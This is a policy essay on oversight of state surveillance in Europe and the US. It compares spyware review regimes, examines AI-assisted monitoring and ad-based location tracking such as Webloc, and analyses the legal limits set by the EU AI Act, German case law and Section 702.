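In November 2025 the CTIVD, the Dutch intelligence oversight body, published two reports on how the services had handled a suspected leak of state secrets. It found three unlawful acts by the civilian service, including taking four years to record that it had shared personal data. It also criticised the military service for using an unaccredited system belonging to the civilian service. Poland's Pegasus system also lacked accreditation, but it took a change of government and a commission of inquiry to establish that. The Dutch finding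 came from routine inspection work, and ministers often act on such findings. In the AIVD and MIVD's *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets*, a letter to parliament about a later inspection of the services' large datasets, the ministers accepted most of the recommendations at least in part.

Dutch safeguards have also become looser. Since July 2024, a temporary law on countries with offensive cyber programmes has let the intelligence services use some powers without prior review by the TIB. Binding supervision by the CTIVD, during and after the use of those powers, partly replaces that review. The services invoked the law in only 1.5 percent of requests in 2025, but the TIB expects them to do so more often.

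### Britain's double lock

Britain uses a "double lock", under which a warrant authorised by a minister cannot take effect until a Judicial Commissioner approves it (commissioner's report on 2019, GUARDINT collection). IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) shows that commissioners considered 3,036 warrants for "targeted equipment interference", the British term for hacking particular devices, and refused eight. Across all powers, they refused 13 applications and asked for more information on 93, most of which they approved after the agency explained or revised them.

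| Who reviewed what | Requests | Refused | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish judges, police surveillance, 2018–2023 | about 56,000 | 75 | 0.13% |
| Polish judges, police surveillance, 2024 | about 8,700 | 110 | 1.3% |
| Dutch TIB, all special powers, 2025 | 4,615 | 206 at first, 60 in the end | 4.5%, then 1.3% |
| British commissioners, hacking of particular devices, 2024 | 3,036 | 8 | 0.3% |

In 2024, Polish judges refused requests at the same rate as the Dutch committee did after revisions, and at about five times the rate of the British commissioners. Refusal rates are a poor way to rank the three systems, though, because the Polish figures cover ordinary phone taps, while the Dutch figures cover everything from hacking to the interception of internet cables. A low rate is also ambiguous, as it was in Poland. The reasons for refusals are more useful than the rate because they show whether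 the reviewer understood the request, and the Dutch committee publishes a good deal about its reasons.

### What inspectors' findings can and cannot show

British intelligence agencies reported 333 errors to the commissioner for 2024, up from 222. The commissioner judged none of them "serious", which would mean that the error had caused someone significant harm and that the public interest required telling that person. Much of the rise came from MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, whose errors in searching large sets of personal data rose from 43 to 113 after it tightened its audits. Most of those were typing mistakes. A rising count can therefore be a sign of better checking, and an agency that reported no errors would be more worrying.

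But most of these errors came to light because the agencies reported them. An officer who reads a political rival's messages has much more reason to hide it than one who mistypes a phone number, so self-reporting is a good way to find mistakes but a poor way to find deliberate abuse. The commissioner saw no attempt to act unlawfully in the reports, but probably would have seen none even if someone had made one.

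Two other British episodes are more informative because in both, somebody withheld the truth or may have. In 2023 the foreign secretary refused to show the commissioner certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority. The commissioner received them in September 2024, after a new foreign secretary had taken office and after he had formally demanded them under his legal powers. It is hard to say which mattered more, but he would not have had to ask a successor if the power to compel were enough by itself. In 2025 the prime minister directed IPCO to investigate how the High Court and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, were given false evidence in an MI5 case about an informant known as Agent X. Britain uses the tribunal as a substitute for notification, and the tribunal depends on the agencies to give it accurate evidence.

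Inspection reports are therefore strongest as evidence when the inspector can investigate without waiting for the agency to volunteer information. The Dutch inspector can do this and has found unlawful acts, so a Dutch abuse of hacking powers would have a fair chance of coming to light. But some of its findings stay secret. In 2025 it gave parliament's intelligence committee a confidential report on the civilian service's treatment of a man it named only as Mr Nissi, and outsiders cannot tell whether the report cleared the service.

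### What the European Parliament asked for

The European Parliament adopted its recommendations on spyware on 15 June 2023, after the PEGA committee's inquiry. Rijtano reports that the Parliament asked governments to strengthen their safeguards, notify people who had been under surveillance, provide effective remedies and give independent bodies the data they need to investigate abuse. It asked the European Commission to propose legislation, create a fund for victims' legal costs and set up an independent laboratory that would examine phones free of charge and produce evidence for courts.

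Sophie in 't Veld, who drafted the committee's report, says national governments refused to cooperate even during the inquiry because they regarded spyware as a matter of national security and none of the EU's business. She calls the Commission "weak and cowardly" for siding with them. Saskia Bricmont also blames governments for hiding behind national security. Both are judging what happened to their own recommendations, so they may not be impartial. Secrecy is a better excuse for not notifying targets, which involves intelligence files, than for not paying victims' lawyers or not examining phones that their owners bring in.

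The laboratory could also help measure the extent of undetected abuse by inviting randomly chosen members of parliaments and journalists to bring in their phones. If it examined 500 phones and found nothing, the true share of infected phones in the wider group would probably be below about 0.6 percent, provided examiners could recognise an infection. The test would still be fairer than counting scandals, because it would not depend on who happened to get a warning.

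### Ban or regulate?

EDRi's *Predatorgate* calls on the EU to ban companies from developing and selling commercial spyware and to ban states from using spyware at all. Much of the argument for a ban is that several checks can fail together when a government wants to watch its opponents, which is when safeguards matter most, and that a later conviction would not cause an election to be rerun. Amnesty International's objection that nobody can audit Predator or limit it to the functions a case requires also supports a ban.

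A ban would also make abuse easier to prove. Where the state can legally use spyware, a trace of Pegasus on a journalist's phone shows only that somebody hacked it, and the victim has to find out whether a judge approved the hack. Under a ban, the trace would itself be evidence of a crime. EDRi adds that Greece has allowed its authorities to use spyware since 2022 without defining the safeguards, and that Austria and Ireland are passing laws to legalise it. If regulation usually goes this way, governments get permission to use spyware first, and the safeguards may follow years later.

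Defenders of regulation point first to serious crimes planned in encrypted apps, where an ordinary wiretap doesn't help. The German police union, the GdP, welcomed the 2025 ruling and called hacking powers indispensable. The Constitutional Court accepted even the online search as proportionate for especially serious crimes. The European Parliament also asked for stronger safeguards, and the Venice Commission focused its 2024 report on how to regulate spyware.

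Opponents of a European ban can also argue that it would bind the governments most likely to obey it but would not stop a foreign state from hacking a Spanish minister. Agencies determined to carry on might build their own tools, and abuse could then become harder to discover. Much of what the public knows about Pegasus emerged because WhatsApp could sue the company that sold it and question its executives under oath, which nobody could do to a government agency building spyware in secret.

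The disagreement is largely about whether governments would accept conditions strict enough to matter. Serious conditions would include a tool that cannot do more than the order allows, servers that the vendor does not control, a reviewer who understands the technology and an inspector with direct access to the logs. Poland's Pegasus would have failed all of them. Germany's version may have met the first, but the public has no proof. Supporters of regulation ought to accept that an agency unable to meet these conditions should not have spyware. In most of the countries with scandals, that would amount to a ban for now.

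The CTIVD is investigating how the Dutch services use their hacking powers. If it finds that they kept to the approvals, that will be better evidence for regulation than years without a scandal. If it finds serious breaches, critics of strict rules will be able to argue that the rules failed to prevent abuse, while supporters will be able to point out that an inspector caught it.

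## How does AI monitoring differ from hacking a phone?

AI monitoring means using AI to search, link, summarise or score data about people, often data that a state already holds or can buy. It usually does not require breaking into a device, which is what the German and Dutch rules on hacking cover. An officer queries the system about a named person or about everyone who fits a description. An agency can also use AI on messages it has taken from a phone.

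### The cost of reading

Pegasus took 85,000 messages from the Polish politician Krzysztof Brejza. At ten seconds a message, one analyst would need about 236 hours, or six working weeks, to read them. If the agencies had taken as many from each of the 578 people they targeted, reading them all would have taken about 76 analyst-years, at 1,800 hours a year. Nobody has published how much they took, but with that many messages, the agencies would have had to choose whose to read.

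A language model makes that choice unnecessary. AI companies charge by the token, which is a fragment of a word. ProcessOne, a messaging software company, measured an average of 40 characters across 474,562 chat messages. Fifty tokens a message is therefore a high estimate, even with the sender's name and the time included, and at that rate Brejza's messages total 4.25 million tokens. The prices below come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one of the strongest models on sale, and OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list that includes the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna.

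| Reader | One person, 85,000 messages | 578 people with as many |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst, ten seconds a message | 236 hours | 76 years of work |
| Claude Fable 5.2, $8 per million tokens | $34 | about $19,700 |
| GPT-6 Luna, $0.10 per million tokens | $0.43 | about $246 |

These are November 2026 prices for reading alone. Having Fable 5.2 write a 500-token note on every thousand messages would add only $1.70 to the cost of Brejza's file.

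The comparison somewhat exaggerates the change, because analysts have long been able to search for a name or keyword instead of reading everything. But a keyword search finds only the words an officer thought of. A model can look for signs that a man has fallen out with his party leader, whatever words he used, though it may also mistake a joke for a quarrel.

There has been a similar fall in the cost of identifying people from their online posts. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. An AI agent with web search was given a summary of each user's posts, with names and links removed, and asked to identify the person. It named 226 of them (67 percent) correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. It cost $1 to $4 a person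 and took minutes, where an investigator might have needed hours. The researchers think the agent relied on clues that a skilled investigator would also notice, so the main change is the price. A careful dissident would be harder to find than these users, who had not tried hard to stay anonymous.

A shortage of analysts used to limit surveillance, which protected people whether or not the law did. Large operations also needed many staff, any of whom might object or talk to a journalist. Six officers with an AI model could now search what 76 analysts would have needed a year to read.

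Using GPT-6 Luna to read ten years of messages from all 38 million people in Poland would cost about $16 million, but no agency has those messages. End-to-end encryption still prevents agencies from getting most of them, so an agency that wants private conversations needs spyware or the phone itself. Other kinds of data are much easier to get.

### Data that nobody has to steal

Webloc tracks phones using data collected for advertising. The Israeli company Cobwebs Technologies developed it, and the American company Penlink now sells it. When an app shows an advertisement, it usually holds an auction that lasts less than a second. The auction sends the phone's advertising identifier, and sometimes its location, to dozens or hundreds of firms that may bid. Other apps contain tracking code that sends the location directly to a third party. Data brokers collect these records and sell them on.

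Citizen Lab's *Uncovering Webloc* (2026), based mostly on leaked and published contract papers dated 2021 to 2023, reports that Webloc gives customers location records for up to 500 million devices, going back as far as three years. The records contain no names, but where a phone spends its nights and working days usually reveals its owner's home and workplace. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier research in which four points in place and time were enough to single out 95 percent of the people in a set of phone records.

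Hungary was the first European country where researchers confirmed the use of Webloc. *Orbán's Spying Kit Revealed* (Panyi, 2026) reports, based on licence documents and anonymous sources, that at least three of the country's civilian intelligence agencies had Cobwebs products from early 2022. The state renewed six Webloc licences in March 2026, a few weeks before Viktor Orbán lost the election. Each licence covers one computer, so the licences limit the number of workstations, not the number of people watched. Penlink disputed Citizen Lab's findings without giving details but did not deny selling to Hungary.

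Webloc leaves no trace on a phone for a forensic laboratory to find. The phone sends its location to advertisers whether or not an intelligence agency later buys the data, so Apple and WhatsApp have no attack to detect or warn users about. An examiner could show that a weather app leaks its user's location, but not that the Hungarian state bought the data.

Examiners could identify Pegasus victims but often could not name the customer, whereas journalists named Webloc's customer but have not identified anyone the Hungarian agencies tracked. Panyi's sources feared that the agencies could use the tools against journalists and the opposition, but gave no direct evidence that they had.

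The institutions that might have noticed these tools being used knew no more than the public. Hungary's data protection authority said it had not heard of Webloc until a journalist asked about it, according to Insight Hungary's *Hungary's prime-minister elect speaks out against corruption during his first press briefing* (2026). It then opened an investigation. In Texas, nearly 20 sheriffs' offices have had access to Tangles, the web-search platform to which Webloc is an add-on. A newspaper there contacted 80 public defenders' offices and a network of more than 60 immigration lawyers, and Citizen Lab recounts that none could point to a court record that mentioned Tangles. Either Tangles contributed to very few prosecutions, or the police did not tell the courts about it.

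More customers have since come to light. In June, *Regierung in Österreich will Menschen mit illegalen Daten orten können* (Meineck, 2026) reported that Austria had bought Webloc. In November, a Bloomberg investigation identified further buyers (Mackay, 2026, *Security Agencies Worldwide Found to Use Ad-Based Surveillance System*). Germany's federal police reportedly use this kind of tool (Meineck, 2026, *Bundespolizei soll Online-Werbung für Überwachung nutzen*). Germany has some of Europe's strictest rules on hacking phones, but they may not apply to a tool that never touches the phone.

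The US immigration agency ICE agreed to pay up to $2.3 million for Tangles and Webloc for the year to September 2026, slightly more than its $2 million contract for the spyware Graphite. Tangles analyzes what people publish. An officer enters a name, phone number or photograph, and Tangles finds matching accounts and maps the person's contacts, interests and attendance at events. ICE also has a tool that monitors more than 200 websites, according to Techdirt's *ICE Has An Internet Surveillance Power Tool* (2025).

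Spyware vendors say they sell only to governments, but the trade in location data has no such limit. Dachwitz (2026) reports in *Sicherheitsbehörden lassen sich mit Werbedaten ausspionieren* ("Security agencies can be spied on with advertising data") that journalists in Austria used data from brokers to reconstruct several sensitive movement profiles. Austria's security agencies also use such data, and a foreign intelligence service could presumably buy what the journalists obtained.

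### Searching by description

An order to hack or tap a phone normally names a person, so a judge can ask what the police suspect that person of.

An officer using Webloc can start with a place by drawing an area on a map and choosing a period, and the system lists the devices that were there. He can also search for devices that appeared in two areas. One screenshot in the leaked papers shows the routes of 103 people within a few blocks of Tel Aviv. Another shows 1,433 location records in parts of Italy and Romania, from which the system identified two phones that had been in both countries. The officer does not have to suspect any of these people when he starts the search, so a judge would have no individual case to examine.

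Suppose an agency uses Webloc to find phones that were in a square during an opposition rally and have also been at the party's headquarters. Those phones probably belong to the party's staff and most committed volunteers, and their locations at night show where their owners live. Péter Magyar says that the services under Orbán watched people who signed up for his party's demonstrations. Nobody has shown that they used Webloc for this, but it would have let them identify demonstrators without the sign-up list.

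Searching by description is sometimes reasonable. Police in Tucson, Arizona, used Webloc to look for phones that had been near a series of burglaries and thefts. The phones kept returning to one apartment, and the search also led to the bar where the suspect worked. The police had no name to put in an order because they were still trying to identify the suspect.

But Tucson also shows how easily police can extend these tools to new uses. The department had bought Tangles and Webloc for sex trafficking investigations, with money from a border security fund. The cases in its own report include a theft of cigarettes worth thousands of dollars, and officers monitored protests when presidential and vice-presidential candidates visited. Spyware needs a new infection for each target, which may fail or be discovered, whereas a police force that has paid for Webloc can run another query for almost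 nothing. The Los Angeles police queried their Cobwebs system 136 times in 2022 and 1,319 times in 2023, though the count does not separate Webloc from Tangles.

### How often the system would be wrong

Spyware copies what a person wrote, while AI monitoring often produces a guess, such as whose face is in a photograph or who is likely to commit a crime, which can be about the wrong person. Hungary's March 2026 purchase included fewer than ten licences for a package called "Full AI", which is understood to add face recognition and automated analysis to Tangles. Nobody has published its error rates. Even a system with a very low error rate can produce mostly wrong answers when it searches a whole population.

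Suppose that 1,000 of Poland's 38 million people are planning serious violence, and that a system scores everyone. It flags 99 percent of the people planning violence and 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would correctly flag 990 people and wrongly flag about 38,000, so about 2.5 percent of the flags would be right.

If *p* is the proportion of real suspects among the people searched, *t* the proportion of them that the system catches, and *f* the proportion of innocent people it flags, then the share of flags that are correct is *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*). In Poland *p* would be 1 in 38,000, so even a small *f* would make most flags wrong.

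| Search | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 38 million people | 990 | about 38,000 | 2.5% |
| All 38 million, with false alarms cut to 0.001% | 990 | 380 | 72% |
| All 38 million, with a second, independent test of everyone flagged | 980 | 38 | 96% |
| 10,000 people already under investigation, including all 1,000 suspects | 990 | 9 | 99% |

The same system is therefore nearly useless on the whole population but excellent on a group that investigators have already narrowed down. Adding a second system helps only if it makes different mistakes. If the first flagged a man because somebody else had registered a phone in his name, a second that used the same register would probably flag him again.

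Officers could check every flag by hand, but at an hour each, 39,000 flags would take about 22 analyst-years, offsetting some of the labour that AI saved. An agency short of staff might skip the checks, or use the score as grounds for a more intrusive measure. A judge who read "flagged by a system that is 99 percent accurate" in a request to hack a phone could easily take it for strong evidence, although the chance that the person was a real suspect would be about 1 in 40.

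Lermen and colleagues use the same relation, with an extra term for matching someone to the wrong profile. They estimate that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, a version of their method could still find about 9 percent of the matches, and 90 percent of its identifications would be correct. Among a million people, that means about nine correct identifications and one wrong one. But they tested only 5,000 profiles with no match, which is too few to confirm an error rate of about one in a million.

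A real search in Texas had the same problem on a small scale. Police were looking for a driver suspected of carrying undocumented immigrants and had a shop receipt. They used Webloc to find six phones that had been at both the shop and an immigration checkpoint. If the driver's phone was one of them, the others belonged to passengers or to people who had stopped at the same shop. The sheriff did not say whether the search led to an arrest.

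The advertising industry admits that much of its location data is inaccurate, and when a phone's exact position is missing, brokers may estimate its city from its internet address. Citizen Lab points out that these errors hardly matter to an agency following one known phone, as long as the phone is in the data. But when an agency searches for everyone who was in a square on Saturday, an inaccurate record can place someone at a protest he never attended.

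Language models can also guess who wrote an anonymous text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 one text at a time, with no web access and no list of candidates. The model named the right reviewer for 55 percent of 15,136 confidential reviews written for a machine learning conference in 2020, and the right account for 31 percent of recent Reddit comments. When it put its confidence at 25 percent or more on the public texts, it was right 87 percent of the time, so an agency could ignore the less confident guesses and rely on most of the others.

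The model recognises people whose writing it probably saw in training. An earlier model in the same study was given 91 stories by writers it did not know and identified none of the writers. A clerk who has published nothing could therefore leak a memo with little risk from this method, while a newspaper columnist posting anonymously would be in much more danger. Journalists, academics and politicians publish a lot, and people like them were also among the main targets in the spyware scandals. Having an AI model rewrite the text helps only partly, because the subject matter still gives clues.

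### Could machine search expose less?

An officer who reads all of Brejza's messages sees what he wrote to his family and friends. A model that looked only for evidence of one suspected offence might pass on 20 of the 85,000 messages, and nobody would read the rest. Under the German law that the Strasbourg court accepted in 1978, an official qualified to be a judge did this filtering and had to read everything to do it.

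An AI system can also record what investigators ask it. A spyware log might contain a phone number and a date, which reveal little about why an officer chose that person. A query in ordinary language, such as "Find anything that would embarrass him", would be better evidence of political spying than anything the Polish inquiry has made public from the Pegasus system itself. Panyi describes CoAnalyst, another product Hungary bought, as a tool that lets investigators question large sets of data in ordinary language. Ordinary-language queries therefore already exist, though no published document shows whether anyone in Hungary logs them.

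An officer who knows his requests are logged can word them to look legitimate. He might ask for "personal relationships that create a risk of blackmail" and get the same embarrassing messages. The privacy benefit also disappears if officers may open the whole file whenever the model's summary interests them.

If an agency's officers read all of 50 people's messages, at 85,000 each, they see 4.25 million messages. If a model instead searches 10,000 people's messages and passes on 20 from each, officers see only 200,000, but the state has searched 200 times as many people. Someone who thinks the harm lies mainly in strangers reading private messages should prefer the AI search, but someone who thinks it lies in the state being able to search its critics at will should not, because AI makes that easier even if officers read very little.

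### Where the comparison with spyware is weak

Webloc intrudes much less on any one person than Pegasus does. It holds no private messages and cannot switch on a microphone. Penlink says Webloc contains only location data tied to device identifiers, from providers that obtain users' consent and filter out sensitive places. Citizen Lab could not verify this, and a sales document from 2025 advertises "demographic insights". Even by Citizen Lab's account, though, the data is less revealing than ten years of conversations. Penlink also says customers use its tools to find kidnapped children and fight trafficking. A court might reasonably accept a lower threshold for locating a phone than for copying its contents.

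Much of what is troubling about these systems also predates modern AI. Webloc is largely a database with a map, and long before it was sold, police could ask telephone companies which phones had connected to a mast. The trade in personal data made searches by description possible, and AI makes them easier and extends them to free text and photographs. A ban on buying location data would stop much of what Webloc does, even if the ban did not mention AI.

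The supplier also has less control over an AI model than over spyware. Pegasus depended on NSO's servers, and Graphite on Paragon's updates. An agency can download some capable models and run them on its own computers, where the developer cannot switch them off or see how the agency uses them. A broker or regulator could still cut off the supply of new location data, which a tracking system constantly needs because old records gradually lose their value.

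An agency that uses a model through its maker's service may give intercepted messages to a foreign company, a problem familiar from Poland. By default, Anthropic keeps what users send to its Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring. This might let the company notice an agency searching for government critics, but the company would also hold the messages the agency had intercepted.

There is also much less evidence that governments have abused AI monitoring. Examiners have confirmed spyware on the phones of European journalists and politicians, but no European has yet shown that a government used AI monitoring against them for political reasons. Abuse is better documented in the United States, where an internal report found that the Department of Homeland Security had used Tangles to compile dossiers on Black Lives Matter protesters in Portland in 2020. Europe may have had no such cases,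 or its authorities may have kept them secret. When Citizen Lab asked British police forces about Webloc, five said they held no information on it and 39 would neither confirm nor deny that they did.

Some companies and agencies are involved in both kinds of surveillance. A founder of Cobwebs who now runs Penlink's international business holds an indirect interest in Quadream, a vendor whose customers used its spyware against journalists and opposition politicians. Cobwebs once offered Trapdoor, which sent people phishing links and which Citizen Lab believes could help a customer install malware. Hungary's intelligence services have had both Pegasus and Webloc. An agency with both could use Webloc's location data to find out who attends a meeting, then use Pegasus to hack the phone of whoever seems most interesting. A judge who saw only the request to hack the phone might never learn how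 the agency had found its target.

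## What limits on AI monitoring exist today?

AI monitoring usually involves no hacking, so lawmakers and judges have had to find other grounds for limiting it. The European Union bans certain uses of AI. Germany's Constitutional Court has set a threshold for searching data that the police already hold, and the US Congress is debating whether officers should need a warrant for similar searches.

### The EU's bans

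The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its first bans, listed in Article 5, have applied since 2 February 2025. Five of them could restrict state surveillance of the population.

| Banned use | What the ban leaves out |
|---|---|
| Scoring people over time on their behaviour or personality, if the score leads to unfair treatment | Treatment that is proportionate and related to the context the data came from |
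| Predicting that someone will commit a crime, based solely on profiling or personality traits | Support for a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts about a crime |
| Building face databases by indiscriminately scraping the internet or CCTV footage | Databases built in other ways |
| Using faces or other body data to infer a person's politics, religion or sexual orientation | Inferences from other data, such as posts or locations; sorting of biometric data in law enforcement |
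| Live identification of people by face or other body data in public places, for law enforcement | Three listed purposes; searches of older recordings |

Police who want to know who attended an opposition rally may not match faces live, because identifying attendees is not one of the three permitted purposes. The ban on live identification does not apply if they film the rally and search the recording the next day. If they use Webloc to list the phones at the rally, none of the five bans clearly applies, because the tool works from location records and may not count as AI. All three methods could lead the police to much the same people.

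The ban on predicting crime covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits. A system that scored all 38 million Poles for future violence from their age, address and personality would break the ban. If the system instead searched their messages for talk of weapons, the police could argue that it was looking for facts. A regulator could reply that the ban's exception covers only people whom verifiable facts already link to crime, which cannot be true of a whole population.

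Live identification has the most detailed safeguards, and they resemble the Strasbourg checks on wiretaps. The police may use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find a suspect in certain crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Each country must first pass a law allowing it and may set stricter rules. The police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and get approval from a judge or an independent authority for each use.

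In an emergency they may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours, compared with five days for secret surveillance in Poland. If approval is refused, they must stop at once and delete everything.

The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a particular person they are looking for, but it still has to scan everyone who walks past, so even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. The Act therefore forbids any decision that harms a person and is based only on the system's output.

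The judge decides whether to approve a search based on the evidence the police present, which was also the weakness in Poland. The police must report each use to the data protection authority and to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Countries must tell the European Commission how many requests judges decided and with what result, and the Commission publishes yearly reports based on the combined national figures. But Article 5 does not require anyone to tell the people identified. The authorities would also need another way to learn of searches run without approval, since the officers responsible would presumably not report them.

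### Logs from 2027, or 2030

The Act also has rules for "high-risk" systems, which include tools for identifying people remotely by their faces, but these rules do not apply yet. They are closer to the safeguards that the spyware cases show are needed, since they cover automatic logs, human oversight and accuracy.

Under the original timetable, every part of the Act would have applied by 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed that in July. High-risk systems classed by their use, including face identification, now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said the technical standards were late and the national bodies that check compliance were not ready. Their explanation is plausible, because a company can hardly build a log to an unfinished standard.

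A second extension, more important for surveillance, exempts high-risk systems already in use when the rules start, unless their design changes significantly. Even without such changes, systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A police force that installs a face search system in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the Act requires a log. The bans in Article 5 have no such grace period. On 2 December 2026, two bans that the regulation added to that article took effect, covering sexual images of real people made without their consent and child sexual abuse material.

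The regulation also strengthened enforcement against companies. For the systems it supervises directly, the Commission's AI Office may enter business premises in the EU, copy records, order a company to give it access to its AI, and impose daily penalties until the company complies. José Luis Calama, the Spanish judge whose letters to Israel about NSO Group went unanswered, had no comparable powers. The power to enter premises may not help against a foreign vendor, however, since it may have none in the EU.

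Each EU country enforces the rules against its own police, setting the penalties and running the authority that investigates. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can get the documents they need through that authority. A new government cannot repeal the bans on its own, because changing them takes a vote of the European Parliament and the member states, but it can appoint regulators who enforce them less actively.

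### The exclusion for national security

None of these rules applies to AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, a law firm's online edition of the text, includes this exclusion and Recital 24, which explains it. The exclusion applies whether an intelligence agency or a private contractor does the work. It also covers AI that runs outside the EU and only sends its results to an agency inside.

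Recital 24 covers systems with more than one use. If an intelligence agency lends its system to the police, even temporarily, the Act applies to the police use. A vendor that sells one product for both police work and national security must make it comply. But an intelligence agency that buys a product made for the police may use it for national security without following the Act. If Hungary's intelligence agencies use the face recognition in their "Full AI" package only for national security, the Act's bans do not apply to them, even if Penlink has to make the product follow EU rules for police customers elsewhere.

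Much therefore depends on which agency does the work and how it labels that work. If Poland's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau had used AI to analyse Krzysztof Brejza's messages in a corruption case, the Act would have treated this as law enforcement. The Internal Security Agency could have run the same analysis outside the Act by calling it national security. Some governments use that label freely. Greek prosecutors, for example, signed thousands of national-security orders a year.

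The AI Act's national security exclusion may be broader than EU law permits. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that it conflicts with *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. The court held that national security takes an activity outside EU law only if the state acts alone, so EU law still applies when a state makes private companies take part. Yet the member states extended the AI Act's exclusion to private actors.

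The 2020 ruling also defined national security fairly narrowly. It covers threats that could seriously destabilise the country, such as terrorism, and that are more serious and specific than the general risk of crime or unrest. Reading a campaign manager's messages would hardly meet that definition. But Vogiatzoglou points out that the line between national and public security is hard to draw in practice, and impossible to draw when a company is still building the product. She cites the Pegasus scandal as a bad precedent, because governments invoked national security to keep EU institutions out.

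She argues that if private companies first collected the data, EU data protection law applies even when a security agency analyses it. Private apps and brokers collect everything in Webloc, so on this reading Hungary's data protection authority, which opened an investigation into Webloc in 2026, could apply EU law to the intelligence agencies. The government could answer that the 2020 ruling concerned companies that the state had compelled to help, whereas a broker sells willingly. It would be odd if a state could escape EU law by buying data it could not lawfully demand, but the ruling did not have to decide that question.

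### The AI convention and the older treaty

The Council of Europe, which set up the Strasbourg human rights court, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them, and lets each country decide how to deal with other companies. A country need not apply it to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", according to the text quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises this as a "blanket exemption" and notes that, like the EU's exemption, it applies to any type of organisation.

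The treaty is not yet in force. It takes effect at least three months after five signatories have ratified it, including three member states of the Council of Europe. The Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including Israel and the United States, but only the EU had ratified. The EU has declared that it will apply the treaty to companies through the AI Act, so the treaty adds little to what European companies already have to do.

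The 1950 European Convention on Human Rights has no such exclusion. Klass, Zakharov and Szabó all concerned surveillance for security purposes, and the Strasbourg court examined each law in full. An intelligence agency that searches intercepted messages with AI therefore still needs a clear law, independent supervision and a remedy, even where the AI Act does not apply. The weakness is that governments can be slow to comply. Ten years after the Szabó ruling, campaigners were still asking Hungary for independent approval of surveillance.

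### Germany's threshold for searching police files

On 16 February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that laws in Hesse and Hamburg letting police analyse their stored data automatically were unconstitutional. The laws allowed officers to connect separate databases and search across all of them, as JURIST's *German constitutional court declares police use of automated data analysis unconstitutional* (2023) explains.

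The court treated a new search of data the police had already collected as a separate intrusion on privacy that needs its own justification. Suppose a woman once reported a burglary, later witnessed a car crash, and has her number in the phone of a man arrested for selling drugs. Each file is harmless on its own, and the police have good reason to keep it, but a search across all three could make her look like a drug dealer's contact who keeps turning up in police records.

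Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set the threshold for automated police data analysis at an "identifiable danger", according to DW's *German court says police use of crime data tech 'unlawful'* (2023). The police need facts that point to a particular threat, and a general wish to prevent crime is not enough. According to the court's press release, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the two states' laws put hardly any limit on which data the police could use or how they could analyse it, and the conditions for starting a search fell far short of that threshold. A state that wants a lower threshold has to limit the data or the methods.

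This threshold would rule out scoring a whole population or searching for everyone at a rally, unless there was a specific threat. It would allow a search for the associates of a man who, according to informers, is planning an attack. Unlike the AI Act's bans, it does not depend on whether the data shows faces or the software counts as AI.

Hesse's law dated from June 2018, more than four and a half years before the ruling. The Federal Constitutional Court (2023) let the Hesse police carry on under stricter conditions until the state passed a new law, or until 30 September 2023 at the latest. Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, responded on the day of the ruling. Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023) reports that he read it as permission for automated analysis within limits and announced a legal basis for Bavaria's own cross-database search system. He was right that the court had not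 banned the technique. His response also shows that the ruling influences states that were not parties to the case.

The ruling covers police powers to prevent crime but not the powers of intelligence services. It concerned data that the police had stored, so it leaves open whether the same threshold applies when officers buy location records, as Germany's federal police reportedly do. Anyone can read a police law and challenge it, but people wouldn't notice an individual search of their data. If an officer ignored the threshold, someone would have to find the search in the police's own records.

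### Section 702 and the warrant dispute

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies make American communications and cloud companies hand over the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad. A court approves the programme each year, but the agencies don't need individual warrants. When an American writes to one of these foreigners, the agencies get the American's messages too. Privacy groups want to require a warrant before officers search this material for an American's communications. That would treat the search as a separate intrusion from the collection, as the German court did with police data.

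Congress came close to a smaller change. On 29 April 2026 the House of Representatives voted 235 to 191 to renew the law for three years, with tougher criminal penalties for abuse. The bill would also have required the FBI to write a statement for searches involving Americans' information, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). A written statement is weaker than a warrant because nobody outside the agency has to approve it, but an inspector could check it later.

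The next day President Donald Trump signed an extension instead, but it lasted only until 12 June, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill S. 4465 Signed into Law* (2026). The House then rejected a further extension to 2 July. Most Democrats voted against it because Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting director of national intelligence, and some conservatives joined them, according to Axios' *House rejects last-ditch FISA extension ahead of Friday deadline* (2026). In *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), the American privacy group EPIC blames Republican leaders for refusing votes on reforms. The Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026) reports that the law lapsed for the first time since Congress passed it in 2008.

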